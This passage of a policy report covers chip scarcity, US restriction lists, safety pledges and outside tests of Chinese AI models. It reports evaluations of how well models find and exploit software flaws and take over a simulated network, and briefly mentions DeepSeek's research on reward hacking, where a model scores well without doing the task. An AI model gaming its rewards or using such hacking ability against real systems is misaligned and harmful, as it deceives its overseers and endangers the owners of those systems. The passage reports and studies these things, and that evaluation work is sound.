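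State-backed users have therefore had priority access to hardware that most of their competitors did not want. Demand could rise quickly, however. Triolo thinks the Atlas 950 could be a "game changer" once leading developers have tested it. If so, priority access would be worth much more in 2027 than in 2026.

Local governments also help smaller companies pay for compute. In 2025, according to MERICS, vouchers typically covered 20 to 50 per cent of a start-up's compute costs, and Shenzhen's scheme was worth up to 500 million yuan a year in total. Vouchers don't give a city voting rights in a company, but a start-up that needs them every year has another reason to stay on good terms with the city government.

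### Independent developers could rent abroad

Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote the collection's section on compute, concluded that Chinese developers still trained their frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips accessed through foreign partners. Triolo wrote that Moonshot had allegedly used Blackwells in South-East Asia. He gave no data centre, number of chips or date, so the allegation is weak evidence about Moonshot in particular. It is plausible, since Moonshot trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model while few Blackwells could legally enter China.

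Renting chips requires foreign currency, a provider willing to accept a Chinese customer and, ideally, foreign revenue. Graylin found that paying users abroad had become the main source of growth for Chinese developers, because few customers in China pay for text models. Moonshot and other developers with foreign users were therefore well placed to rent, unlike a state-aligned developer that served Chinese ministries. Until November, the Chinese government had less influence over the rental market than over any other part of the chip economy.

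The November rule threatens this advantage more than any earlier control. Platform companies are also losing capacity abroad, but they have H200s in China, large orders for weaker cards and their own clouds. A start-up that trained on rented chips may have little else. Triolo predicted that Moonshot and Alibaba would start with inference and smaller jobs on Ascend, and would move their main training runs there only if Huawei's new system proved reliable or the risks of relying on Nvidia became unacceptable. He also expected Chinese developers to get more Nvidia chips outside China. The rule has made that second forecast out of date, and it gives Moonshot a strong reason to move its main training runs to Ascend sooner.

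Developers still have some ways around the rule. A developer could rent fewer than 760 H200s at each of several unconnected sites, which would work for inference and experiments but not for one large training run. BIS could also grant licences. An exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products for each user, is more likely to help ByteDance than Moonshot.

### Zhipu's move to Huawei chips

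Zhipu has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so its suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. Zhipu later trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips, which looks like a direct result of the listing.

The law alone doesn't explain the change. Before November, US rules did not clearly stop a listed company from renting chips abroad. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted entities. Foreign data centres may still have turned Zhipu away, because operators that depend on Nvidia have a lot to lose by serving a listed customer. Zhipu also had its own reasons to use Ascend, since a model that runs on Chinese chips is easier to sell to state enterprises.

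Zhipu may still be using Nvidia chips, since Triolo mentions only one version of one model. He thinks Zhipu can afford a serious Ascend programme after its recent fundraising, but that running an entire Atlas 950 would be too much for it. He expects it will probably rent capacity from Huawei or a state cloud and adapt selected models to both Ascend and Nvidia chips. Under that arrangement, Zhipu's shareholders would stay the same, but a state-backed provider would supply some of its compute.

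Adapting models to Huawei's Ascend chips also takes up engineers' time. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's programming tools, and MERICS noted that a model adapted to one Ascend generation might need significant changes for the next. Graylin counts this time among the effects of chip scarcity. A platform company can assign a team to the problem, but a start-up may have to take people away from improving or testing its next model.

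### Compute costs and outside capital

Rising chip prices were one reported reason for the size of DeepSeek's autumn funding round. At October's prices, the 105.5 billion yuan it raised would buy about 17,600 H200 servers, down from almost 53,000 a year earlier. DeepSeek will not spend it all on H200s, but the price increase helps explain why a rich founder might stop funding the company himself. The round also brought in most of DeepSeek's state-linked investors.

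Scarce chips are only one reason Chinese AI developers need so much capital. Alibaba can buy far more hardware than any start-up, yet its capital spending rose 75 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, to 67.68 billion yuan, while its net profit fell 75 per cent. It then sold about 10.2 billion dollars' worth of new shares (Lee, 2026, *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*). American companies, which face no chip restrictions, are also spending enormous sums. Scarcity adds to these already growing costs by raising the price of each unit of compute.

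Where the money comes from matters more for state control. Since January 2025, Washington has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that train large models, which removes some of the investors least likely to press Beijing's demands. The main alternatives are platform companies and the state. Lee reports that the government is considering a plan to invest around 2 trillion yuan over five years in a national network of AI data centres. If it goes ahead, a start-up could need to rent computing power from the state even if it refused state investment.

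Graylin found that central and local governments wanted shares in start-ups, and that companies with plans abroad often resisted because state ownership can count against them there. A company that urgently needed chips would find it harder to refuse a state stake.

### Does scarcity favour state-aligned developers?

Until November 2026 the platform companies gained most, receiving American licences, the largest known deliveries of H200s and some of the overseas computing capacity. State-aligned developers had priority access to Huawei's new systems, but they got weaker chips and had not produced a model to rival Kimi K3. Independent developers with foreign revenue could work around the controls at a cost. Zhipu, which is on the US Entity List, moved closest to Huawei and the state clouds.

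The November rule shifts the balance towards state-aligned developers. It takes compute from companies that train abroad but not from China Telecom, which trains in China. Developers that lose rented Blackwells must turn to H200s that need Beijing's approval, Ascend chips that officials help to allocate, or a platform company's cloud. Each option makes an independent developer more dependent on someone the Chinese government can influence. No one has yet measured the size of the shift, which depends on licences, enforcement after February and how well the Atlas 950 works.

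American policy is only partly responsible for this. Beijing began pushing for self-sufficiency in chips years before ChatGPT, and it has kept H200s out of the mainland even when Washington was willing to sell them. State-backed data centres would probably still have to buy Chinese chips without American controls.

Supporters of the controls can accept this account and still think the policy works. In Graylin's summary of their case, the controls were meant to create the two-generation gap and make developers lose time adapting software, and congressional projections put a Chinese equivalent of the H200 in 2028. Critics answer that the workarounds will be permanent, while American controls can change with each administration. Graylin thinks the controls impose a real burden, but that further tightening brings diminishing returns and damages trust. For safety cooperation, the relevant drawback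 is that tightening weakens the developers with the most freedom to deal with foreigners.

No reported case shows a Chinese official using chips to reward or punish a developer for its foreign contacts. But officials could do so without leaving a record, because they rarely have to give a reason for how they allocate chips.

### Does scarcity cut safety testing?

Several Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe. They argued that a developer short of chips will use what it has to train and sell models and will cut corners on testing. They also said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese developers have more compute.

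The people who made this argument also want the chips. They gave no figures for testing budgets, and the compute needed for many tests is small. Suppose a developer gave a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 a set of 10,000 long tasks, each using a million tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token:

2 × 37 billion parameters × 10 billion tokens ≈ 7.4 × 10^20 operations

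That is about 0.02 per cent of the compute for V3's main training run. It would take under three hours on 760 H200s, the number a foreign data centre can still rent to Chinese companies without a licence, even at a tenth of the advertised speed. Developers can also run such tests on Chinese chips, which are better suited to running models than to training them. More thorough work, such as retraining a model to remove its safeguards and measure what it could do without them, takes more compute, but it would still be a small share of a frontier developer's total.

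Graylin's own observations point to priorities rather than a lack of compute. He found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance with rules they already consider burdensome. Loss of human control was largely absent from their priorities. The filing rules set no pass mark for tests of whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, so a company that does only what the law requires has no reason to spend compute on them, however much it has. Beijing's own limits on chip imports also weaken the complaint.

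A better version of the argument is that a lack of better chips takes people and time away from safety testing. The engineers who adapt a model to Ascend are often those who understand it well enough to test it, and a company that has fallen behind because of its hardware will be in more of a hurry to release. This effect is probably real, but more chips would reduce it only if managers used the time saved for testing. If developers published what they spend on safety tests, anyone could check whether Moonshot and Alibaba, which have access to better chips, test more than Zhipu, as they should if the argument is right.

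The argument still matters for diplomacy, because Chinese developers who believe it will see an American request for more testing as hypocritical. A foreign institute could respond by offering compute on its own machines, for tests only, without transferring any chips.

### What the Entity List forbids

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the US Commerce Department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. The department added Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, both over alleged help to China's military. Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

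Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, and for Zhipu and the Beijing Academy the department normally refuses. The rules apply to an item wherever it is, so a company in London or Singapore may also need a licence to pass on American software. Technology includes unpublished know-how, and sharing it in a private conversation can count as an export. An American evaluator would need a licence to give Zhipu an unpublished set of hacking tests or to teach its engineers a confidential method for removing dangerous abilities from a model. A British institute can more freely share material it wrote itself, as long as the material contains little American technology.

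US export rules do not cover published information. A foreign researcher may send Zhipu a published paper, point it to open-source testing code or give a talk at a conference open to the interested public, even if Zhipu's staff are in the audience. Research intended for publication is also largely exempt. Since 2022 the Commerce Department has also let companies share some less sensitive technology with listed organisations when they work together on technical standards, which could include standards for safety tests.

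The list restricts what goes to an organisation far more than what comes from it. An American laboratory may download GLM-5.4, test it, publish the results for Zhipu to read, and receive Zhipu's own test results. A shared evaluation is therefore possible if both sides use public tests and publish what they find. Cooperation is harder when a finding is too dangerous to publish, such as a way to make a model help with a biological weapon, because sending the details privately to Zhipu could require a licence.

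The same limits reduce the Beijing Academy's value as a meeting place. Foreign scientists can attend its open events and present published work, but a closed workshop on unpublished methods carries legal risk for American participants. Cautious university lawyers may advise against attending either. The listing applies to organisations. WireScreen notes that none of the 52 people on The Wire China's February 2025 list of Chinese AI leaders was under personal American sanctions, although 12 of them worked at a restricted institution. StepFun's chairman, Yin Qi, also runs Megvii, which is restricted. That does not put StepFun on the list, but a foreign visitor meeting Yin would need to know which company he was representing.

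### What the Section 1260H list forbids

The Defense Department keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, called the Section 1260H list after the part of the 2021 defence law that requires it. Tencent has been on it since January 2025, and the department added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. Since 30 June 2026 the department may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from mid-2027 it may not buy goods that contain their products.

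The list places almost no legal restrictions on foreign safety partners. It creates no licence requirement, so an American evaluator may exchange unpublished test methods with Alibaba under the same rules as for any other Chinese company. Its effect is on reputation, since an American developer that sells to the Pentagon may not want to explain a joint project with a "Chinese military company" to Congress, even if the project is legal and deals with accidents. The chip controls do not depend on either list, because they cover every company headquartered in China.

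### Requests for delisting

Graylin's Chinese contacts asked most often for removal from US restriction lists, ahead of access to chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. They said removal would be easy for Washington to grant and highly symbolic for Beijing. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against designations they consider unjustified. Huawei is not part of the request because it has accepted internally that its listing is permanent.

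Graylin reports that sceptics think delisting would give up real capability in return for goodwill. This objection applies more to Zhipu than to Alibaba. Taking Alibaba off the Section 1260H list would not let it buy more Blackwell chips, since the chip controls would still apply. Removing Zhipu from the Entity List would restore its access to ordinary American software and technical advice, but it would still need a licence for advanced chips. The US government would lose some leverage in both cases, though it could relist either company if relations soured.

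Graylin favours a conditional trial with a few companies. For safety, the Beijing Academy would be a better first choice than Alibaba, because its listing directly obstructs technical exchange and it trains no model near the frontier. But choosing the academy would be harder to justify politically, because the department claims it does military work. The trial could require something outsiders can check, such as publishing the results of a common set of tests. Graylin doubts that Washington has the officials to run such an arrangement or the political support to sustain it.

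## Safety pledges and what developers publish about their models

Such a trial might require publishing the results of a common set of tests, which would be new for most Chinese developers. Many have signed safety pledges since 2024, but only a few have published much about what harm their models could do if misused.

### The Industry Alliance's commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) is the broadest Chinese pledge. The first 17 signatories include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business) and two state-owned phone operators, China Telecom and China Mobile. Moonshot, StepFun and the state laboratories are not among the 17.

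The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, drafted the pledge. Its president is also the alliance's secretary-general. The pledge is voluntary and carries no penalties, but CAICT also writes industry standards and tests models, so companies have reasons to stay on good terms with it. A signature is therefore weaker evidence of a company's own convictions than it would be if an independent body had asked for it.

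Companies promise to appoint a safety team, set "realistic" risk baselines and have experts attack a model before release to find its weaknesses, known as red-teaming. They also promise to protect data, secure their infrastructure, tell the public about a model's abilities and limits, and research frontier risks. For large models, the tests are to focus on reasoning and decision-making in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The text does not mention weapons or the use of models for hacking. Its closest reference to loss of control is the phrase "uncontrollable elements", used of agents and robots.

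In July 2025 CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua University and others in the CnAISDA network issued an expanded version with seven commitments. It added international cooperation and the prevention of misuse in high-risk settings, but dropped the reference to uncontrollable elements. The English wording changed from "safety" to "security and safety", but the Chinese word was *anquan* in both versions.

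AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary on CnAISDA, treated DeepSeek's absence from this second round as notable. The absence probably means little, because the network's members launched the new version and the published text lists no companies. That same month, DeepSeek reportedly disclosed how it was carrying out the original pledge.

CAICT reported in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, that 22 companies had signed the pledge by January 2026. As of July 2025, 18 companies had disclosed 43 practices, including how they organise safety teams, set risk baselines, run red-team tests and respond to emergencies. That is about 2.4 practices per company, for a pledge with six parts. CAICT described outside checks of the disclosures' accuracy as future work.

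The same report contains indirect evidence that Chinese developers had published little on severe risks. CAICT chose Alibaba's compliance limits as an example, which cover personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For limits on frontier risks, such as help with biological weapons, it chose OpenAI's. CAICT runs the Chinese pledge and would have had good reason to cite a Chinese company if a good example had existed.

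### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries made more specific promises. Each company would set thresholds at which it considered severe risks intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not. The companies also promised to publish these plans in a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The Chinese pledge includes no promise to halt development or deployment and sets no deadline.

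The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, of which only Zhipu is Chinese. The UK government added four companies to its official page on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. They included MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The other two were Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. This brought the total to 20, the number CAICT counted in September 2025. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Chinese platform companies have not signed.

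AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept its promises. Zhipu had still not published a framework in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The index does not cover MiniMax or 01.AI.

Companies elsewhere have done better, but their record is also mixed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with a frontier safety framework, more than double the number a year earlier. All five American developers in the institute's tracking table, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), had published one. But the French company Mistral, an original signatory, was still being urged to publish a full framework in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google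 DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally. Zhipu clearly broke its promise by not publishing, but this is weak evidence that Chinese companies take such promises less seriously than others do.

### The Shanghai framework and its thresholds

The most developed Chinese thresholds come from a state laboratory, Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, deception by models, and models that copy themselves.

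In the framework, a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept, and a yellow line gives early warning before a model reaches it. The two lines create three zones. In the green zone, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, it should suspend development or deployment.

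To place a model in a zone, evaluators consider what it can do, who might misuse it or what else might cause harm, and where it will run. The same model can therefore be safer in one setting than another. For example, a model that can find and exploit software flaws without help might stay in the yellow zone on a closed service that checks its customers and blocks suspicious requests. As a free download, it would be closer to the red line because users could remove its safeguards and nobody could withdraw it.

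Evaluators still have to decide how much help to an attacker is too much, so two laboratories could place the same model in different zones. Many American frameworks have this weakness too, and the institute's reviewers criticised some of them for lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits.

A bigger limitation is that Shanghai AI Laboratory has no authority over Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek, which train stronger models than it does. DeepSeek's risk policy, which requires committee approval for riskier open releases, binds a leading developer, at least on paper.

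Published thresholds have become more important since Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. They would do so only if well-resourced competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause. A Chinese company that took part would need to know its own limit, and the Shanghai framework is the nearest thing to a Chinese proposal for one.

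### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, test results, news reports and a survey sent to the companies. Each expert could choose how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their scores. The panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

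| Company | Overall grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the top scorer | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| Zhipu | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |

Zhipu and DeepSeek had each received a D in December 2025, while Alibaba's grade did not change. All three Chinese companies failed risk assessment, the area most relevant to shared evaluations because it covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. Along with Meta, xAI and Mistral, they also failed existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. xAI and Mistral received an F overall, so very low grades are not limited to Chinese companies.

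The reviewers credited Zhipu with being more open than its Chinese peers and with having some useful procedures for responding to incidents. They praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its makers or users intend. But they gave Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek identically worded recommendations and judged that all three ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation. This suggests the panel had too little information to distinguish the companies by much beyond what they publish.

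Zhipu answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use. They are better read as a measure of what companies have shown the public, since a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will get a poor grade. Some indicators also fit Chinese companies badly, such as participation in the G7's reporting scheme and the EU's code of practice for AI models.

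It also leaves out Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, and it predates several relevant disclosures, including DeepSeek's policy summary.

### What developers disclose about particular models

Zhipu has made the most detailed disclosure about a dangerous ability. On 14 August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During that time the company would strengthen its safeguards and give selected security partners access in controlled environments.

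Zhipu also published GLM-5.3's scores on cybersecurity tests. The model got 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it trailed only those two among the models Zhipu compared. The company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

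These figures are useful to foreign evaluators, who can download the weights and try to reproduce the results. The figures also help advertise the model, which Zhipu trained on cyber tasks and presented as a tool for defenders. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's two-week restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models. The delay gives defenders a short head start but does not stop attackers who wait for it to end.

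Zhipu was less open about a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. People used it under the name Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, before Zhipu confirmed that it had made the model. Until then, a user who found a dangerous flaw would not have known which company to tell.

In October, Moonshot limited its upgraded Kimi's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* listed the change among that month's main safety developments. Moonshot disclosed the restriction even though it had not signed the Seoul commitments and was not on the first list of signatories to the Chinese pledge. A restriction is harder to check than a score because an outsider can't tell whether a weak result reflects Moonshot's safeguards or an ability the model never had. Comparing the model with an unrestricted version would settle this, but only Moonshot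 could provide one.

DeepSeek publishes a great deal about how its models work. In 2025, the version of its R1 paper that passed peer review at *Nature* included safety tests that the first version lacked. The evaluation appendix of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes into detail on search and writing, including 527 comparisons of reports in Chinese. In October, Concordia's newsletter covered the company's work on reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. Western developers also study this safety problem, and DeepSeek has a commercial reason to fix it because cheating makes an agent a worse product.

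Some of the evidence on MiniMax comes from the regulator. In July 2026 the CAC reported on a campaign against AI misuse in which officials had dealt with more than 14,000 products. According to the CAC's account, included in a digest by the law firm Merits & Tree, MiniMax had blocked people from using its models to write viruses and phishing software. Zhipu had built a moderation model for text and images, Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking, and DeepSeek had added checks for abnormal training data. The CAC gave no test results, and it was describing companies that had cooperated with its campaign. Only MiniMax's entry concerns a dangerous ability of the kind a foreign safety institute would test.

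### Does ownership explain who discloses?

| Developer | Pledges signed | Disclosure about misuse or control | Listed | State-linked interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Chinese, Seoul | Hacking scores and a delayed release | Yes | 8.4%, counting Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Chinese, Seoul | Blocking of malware requests, reported by the CAC | Yes | No figure |
| Alibaba | Chinese | Some results on misalignment | Yes | None found in the parent |
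| DeepSeek | Chinese | Risk policy summary, work on reward hacking | No | About 5% |
| Moonshot AI | Not on the first Chinese list | Limits on cyberattacks | No | 18.1% of the Beijing company |

State ownership does not predict which of these companies make safety pledges or publish more about their models. Zhipu and Alibaba had almost identical scores on the index, though government bodies and a state university own part of Zhipu and none of Alibaba's parent company. Among state-aligned developers, China Telecom and China Mobile signed the Chinese pledge, and CAICT reports that China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-aligned, published the fullest set of thresholds, which suggests that founder-controlled companies are not always more open.

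The index offers little evidence that a stock-market listing improves a company's score. The two listed companies scored higher than unlisted DeepSeek, but with only three companies, DeepSeek would come last by chance one time in three. Zhipu is a slightly better test because it listed in January 2026, between two editions of the index, and its grade fell from D to D-. Hong Kong's rules required Zhipu to disclose who controls its votes, but they do not require a company to publish how well its model can hack.

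Having foreign users doesn't necessarily lead a developer to disclose more about safety. Moonshot earns money abroad and announced limits on Kimi, but DeepSeek also has many foreign users and received the lowest grade among the Chinese developers assessed. People who download a free model can't bargain over disclosure as a large customer negotiating a contract can.

The growing capability of Chinese models would better explain why companies with such different owners began to discuss cyber risks at about the same time. Zhipu did so in August, Moonshot in October and Tencent in November, as the models were becoming capable enough for those risks to matter. Washington was also considering ways to regulate open models, which gave the companies a reason to show restraint.

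Five companies are too few to settle the question. Zhipu is listed, partly state-owned, a Seoul signatory and on the US Entity List, so any of these, or its managers' own choices, could explain its openness. DeepSeek's planned listing on the STAR Market in 2027 will allow one more comparison of a company's disclosures before and after listing. A better study would count the same disclosures for every model released by twenty or more developers, including state-owned ones.

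### Are Chinese and Western concerns converging?

Scott Singer bases his case for convergence (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) on similarities between the Chinese commitments and those made in Seoul. Both include safety teams, red-teaming and public information about a model's limits. The main difference is that only the Seoul commitments contain a promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company can't reduce a severe risk.

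Alex Colville of the China Media Project reads the pledge as putting political security first. He points out that the CAC's content standards had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the companies knew about them when they signed in December. He also notes that Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings, yet its model denied that Taiwan had gone through any democratisation.

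The wording of the pledge only partly supports either side. It does not mention socialist values, national unity or political content. Most of it is general security policy, and two of its six commitments deal with ordinary data and infrastructure security. Colville's argument is stronger as an account of the companies' legal obligations, since the filing rules set pass marks only for content.

Colville also reports that two scientists who contributed to the standards had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and his Carnegie colleague Matt Sheehan. Colville sees this as further evidence that the standards reflect how China understands safety. But it also means some of the people drafting China's rules know the foreign debate well and could bring its concerns into later versions.

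*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework showed growing concern about abuse of open models. Concordia reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had raised loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, and a third version of the framework came out the same month. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic saw the laboratory's risk evaluations as close to American and British ones in subject and method.

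How much priority officials give these risks is less clear. President Xi spoke of loss of control at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, but experts in Stanford University's DigiChina *Forum*, a collection of commentary, doubted that he meant what foreign researchers mean by alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk and ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because its authors thought it unlikely in the near term.

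The published evidence shows the most convergence in research and on cyberattacks, which companies have a direct interest in preventing because their own systems and customers could be victims. Biological weapons and loss of control now appear in official documents, but the leading Chinese companies have published far less about them. Convergence on these risks does not address Colville's other objection, that AI which helps an authoritarian government shape what people believe is a catastrophic risk too.

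## Tests of Chinese models by foreign and Chinese evaluators

Outsiders have checked Zhipu's claims about GLM-5.3 more thoroughly than most claims by Chinese developers. After Zhipu published the model's weights in August 2026, government institutes in the United States and Japan, a rival developer and a security firm each tested how well it could attack software. Much of the scrutiny of most other Chinese models has come from the US Commerce Department, which also decides what American technology their developers may buy.

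### The American government's test of DeepSeek

The department's testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and NIST's latest notices use the abbreviation CAISSI. CAISI first evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that they trailed American models in performance, cost and security.

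In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. To combine the scores, it borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

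CAISI estimated every ability and difficulty from the full set of results. It then put abilities on a scale where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds were therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's:

10^((1,260 − 800) ÷ 400) ≈ 14

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with American models only two months older. The scores for each benchmark explain most of the difference between the two assessments.

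| Benchmark (per cent correct) | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 (estimated) | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
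| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the science tests. It scored 14 to 17 points lower than Opus 4.6 on three benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its own report. Two of those, PortBench and the ARC set, are not public, so their tasks are unlikely to have been in V4 Pro's training data.

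CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But its weighting affected the size of the gap. Each field counts for a fifth of the result, and hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each. V4 Pro did badly on both, and those two tests make up 40 per cent of the result, while the three mathematics tests together make up 20 per cent. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks. A gap of eight months is a fair estimate for difficult, unfamiliar work, but too long for exam-style questions.

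### Hacking tests by two governments

Outside evaluators have tested hacking more than any other dangerous ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. It also ran them on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

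UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that on short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both did less well on a simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro did worse than an Anthropic model seven months older. The institute put the overall gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

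CAISI used different hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and also found it similar to Opus 4.6. The two institutes are not fully independent, because they are close partners and both use the British testing software Inspect. But they chose their tasks separately, and Britain does not run the American restriction lists, so a shared political bias is less likely. The results for V4 Pro differ more. The gap was five months on the British short tasks and eight months in CAISI's evaluation, which measured general ability. The British network test gives a figure closer to CAISI's.

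Cost also matters because an attacker can try many times. At the developers' list prices, one full attempt at the simulated network cost about 85 dollars with Opus 4.6, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with V4 Pro.

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot had opened the model to users on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a rare case of outside results appearing before a Chinese model's weights. The institutes used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which gives credit for each stage of turning a flaw into an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running the attacker's own code on the target,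 while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. The network has no defenders and was built with a way in, so this is stronger evidence of a danger to small, badly protected organisations than to well-defended ones. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model, and did not explain what kind of access they had.

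### Agreement on GLM-5.3

Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, brought a much larger improvement. The company reported a score of 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop attacks had more than doubled, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

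Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, finding that the model could build complete attacks without help. They also cite CAISI's finding, published on 17 September, that no open-weight model was better at hacking than GLM-5.3.

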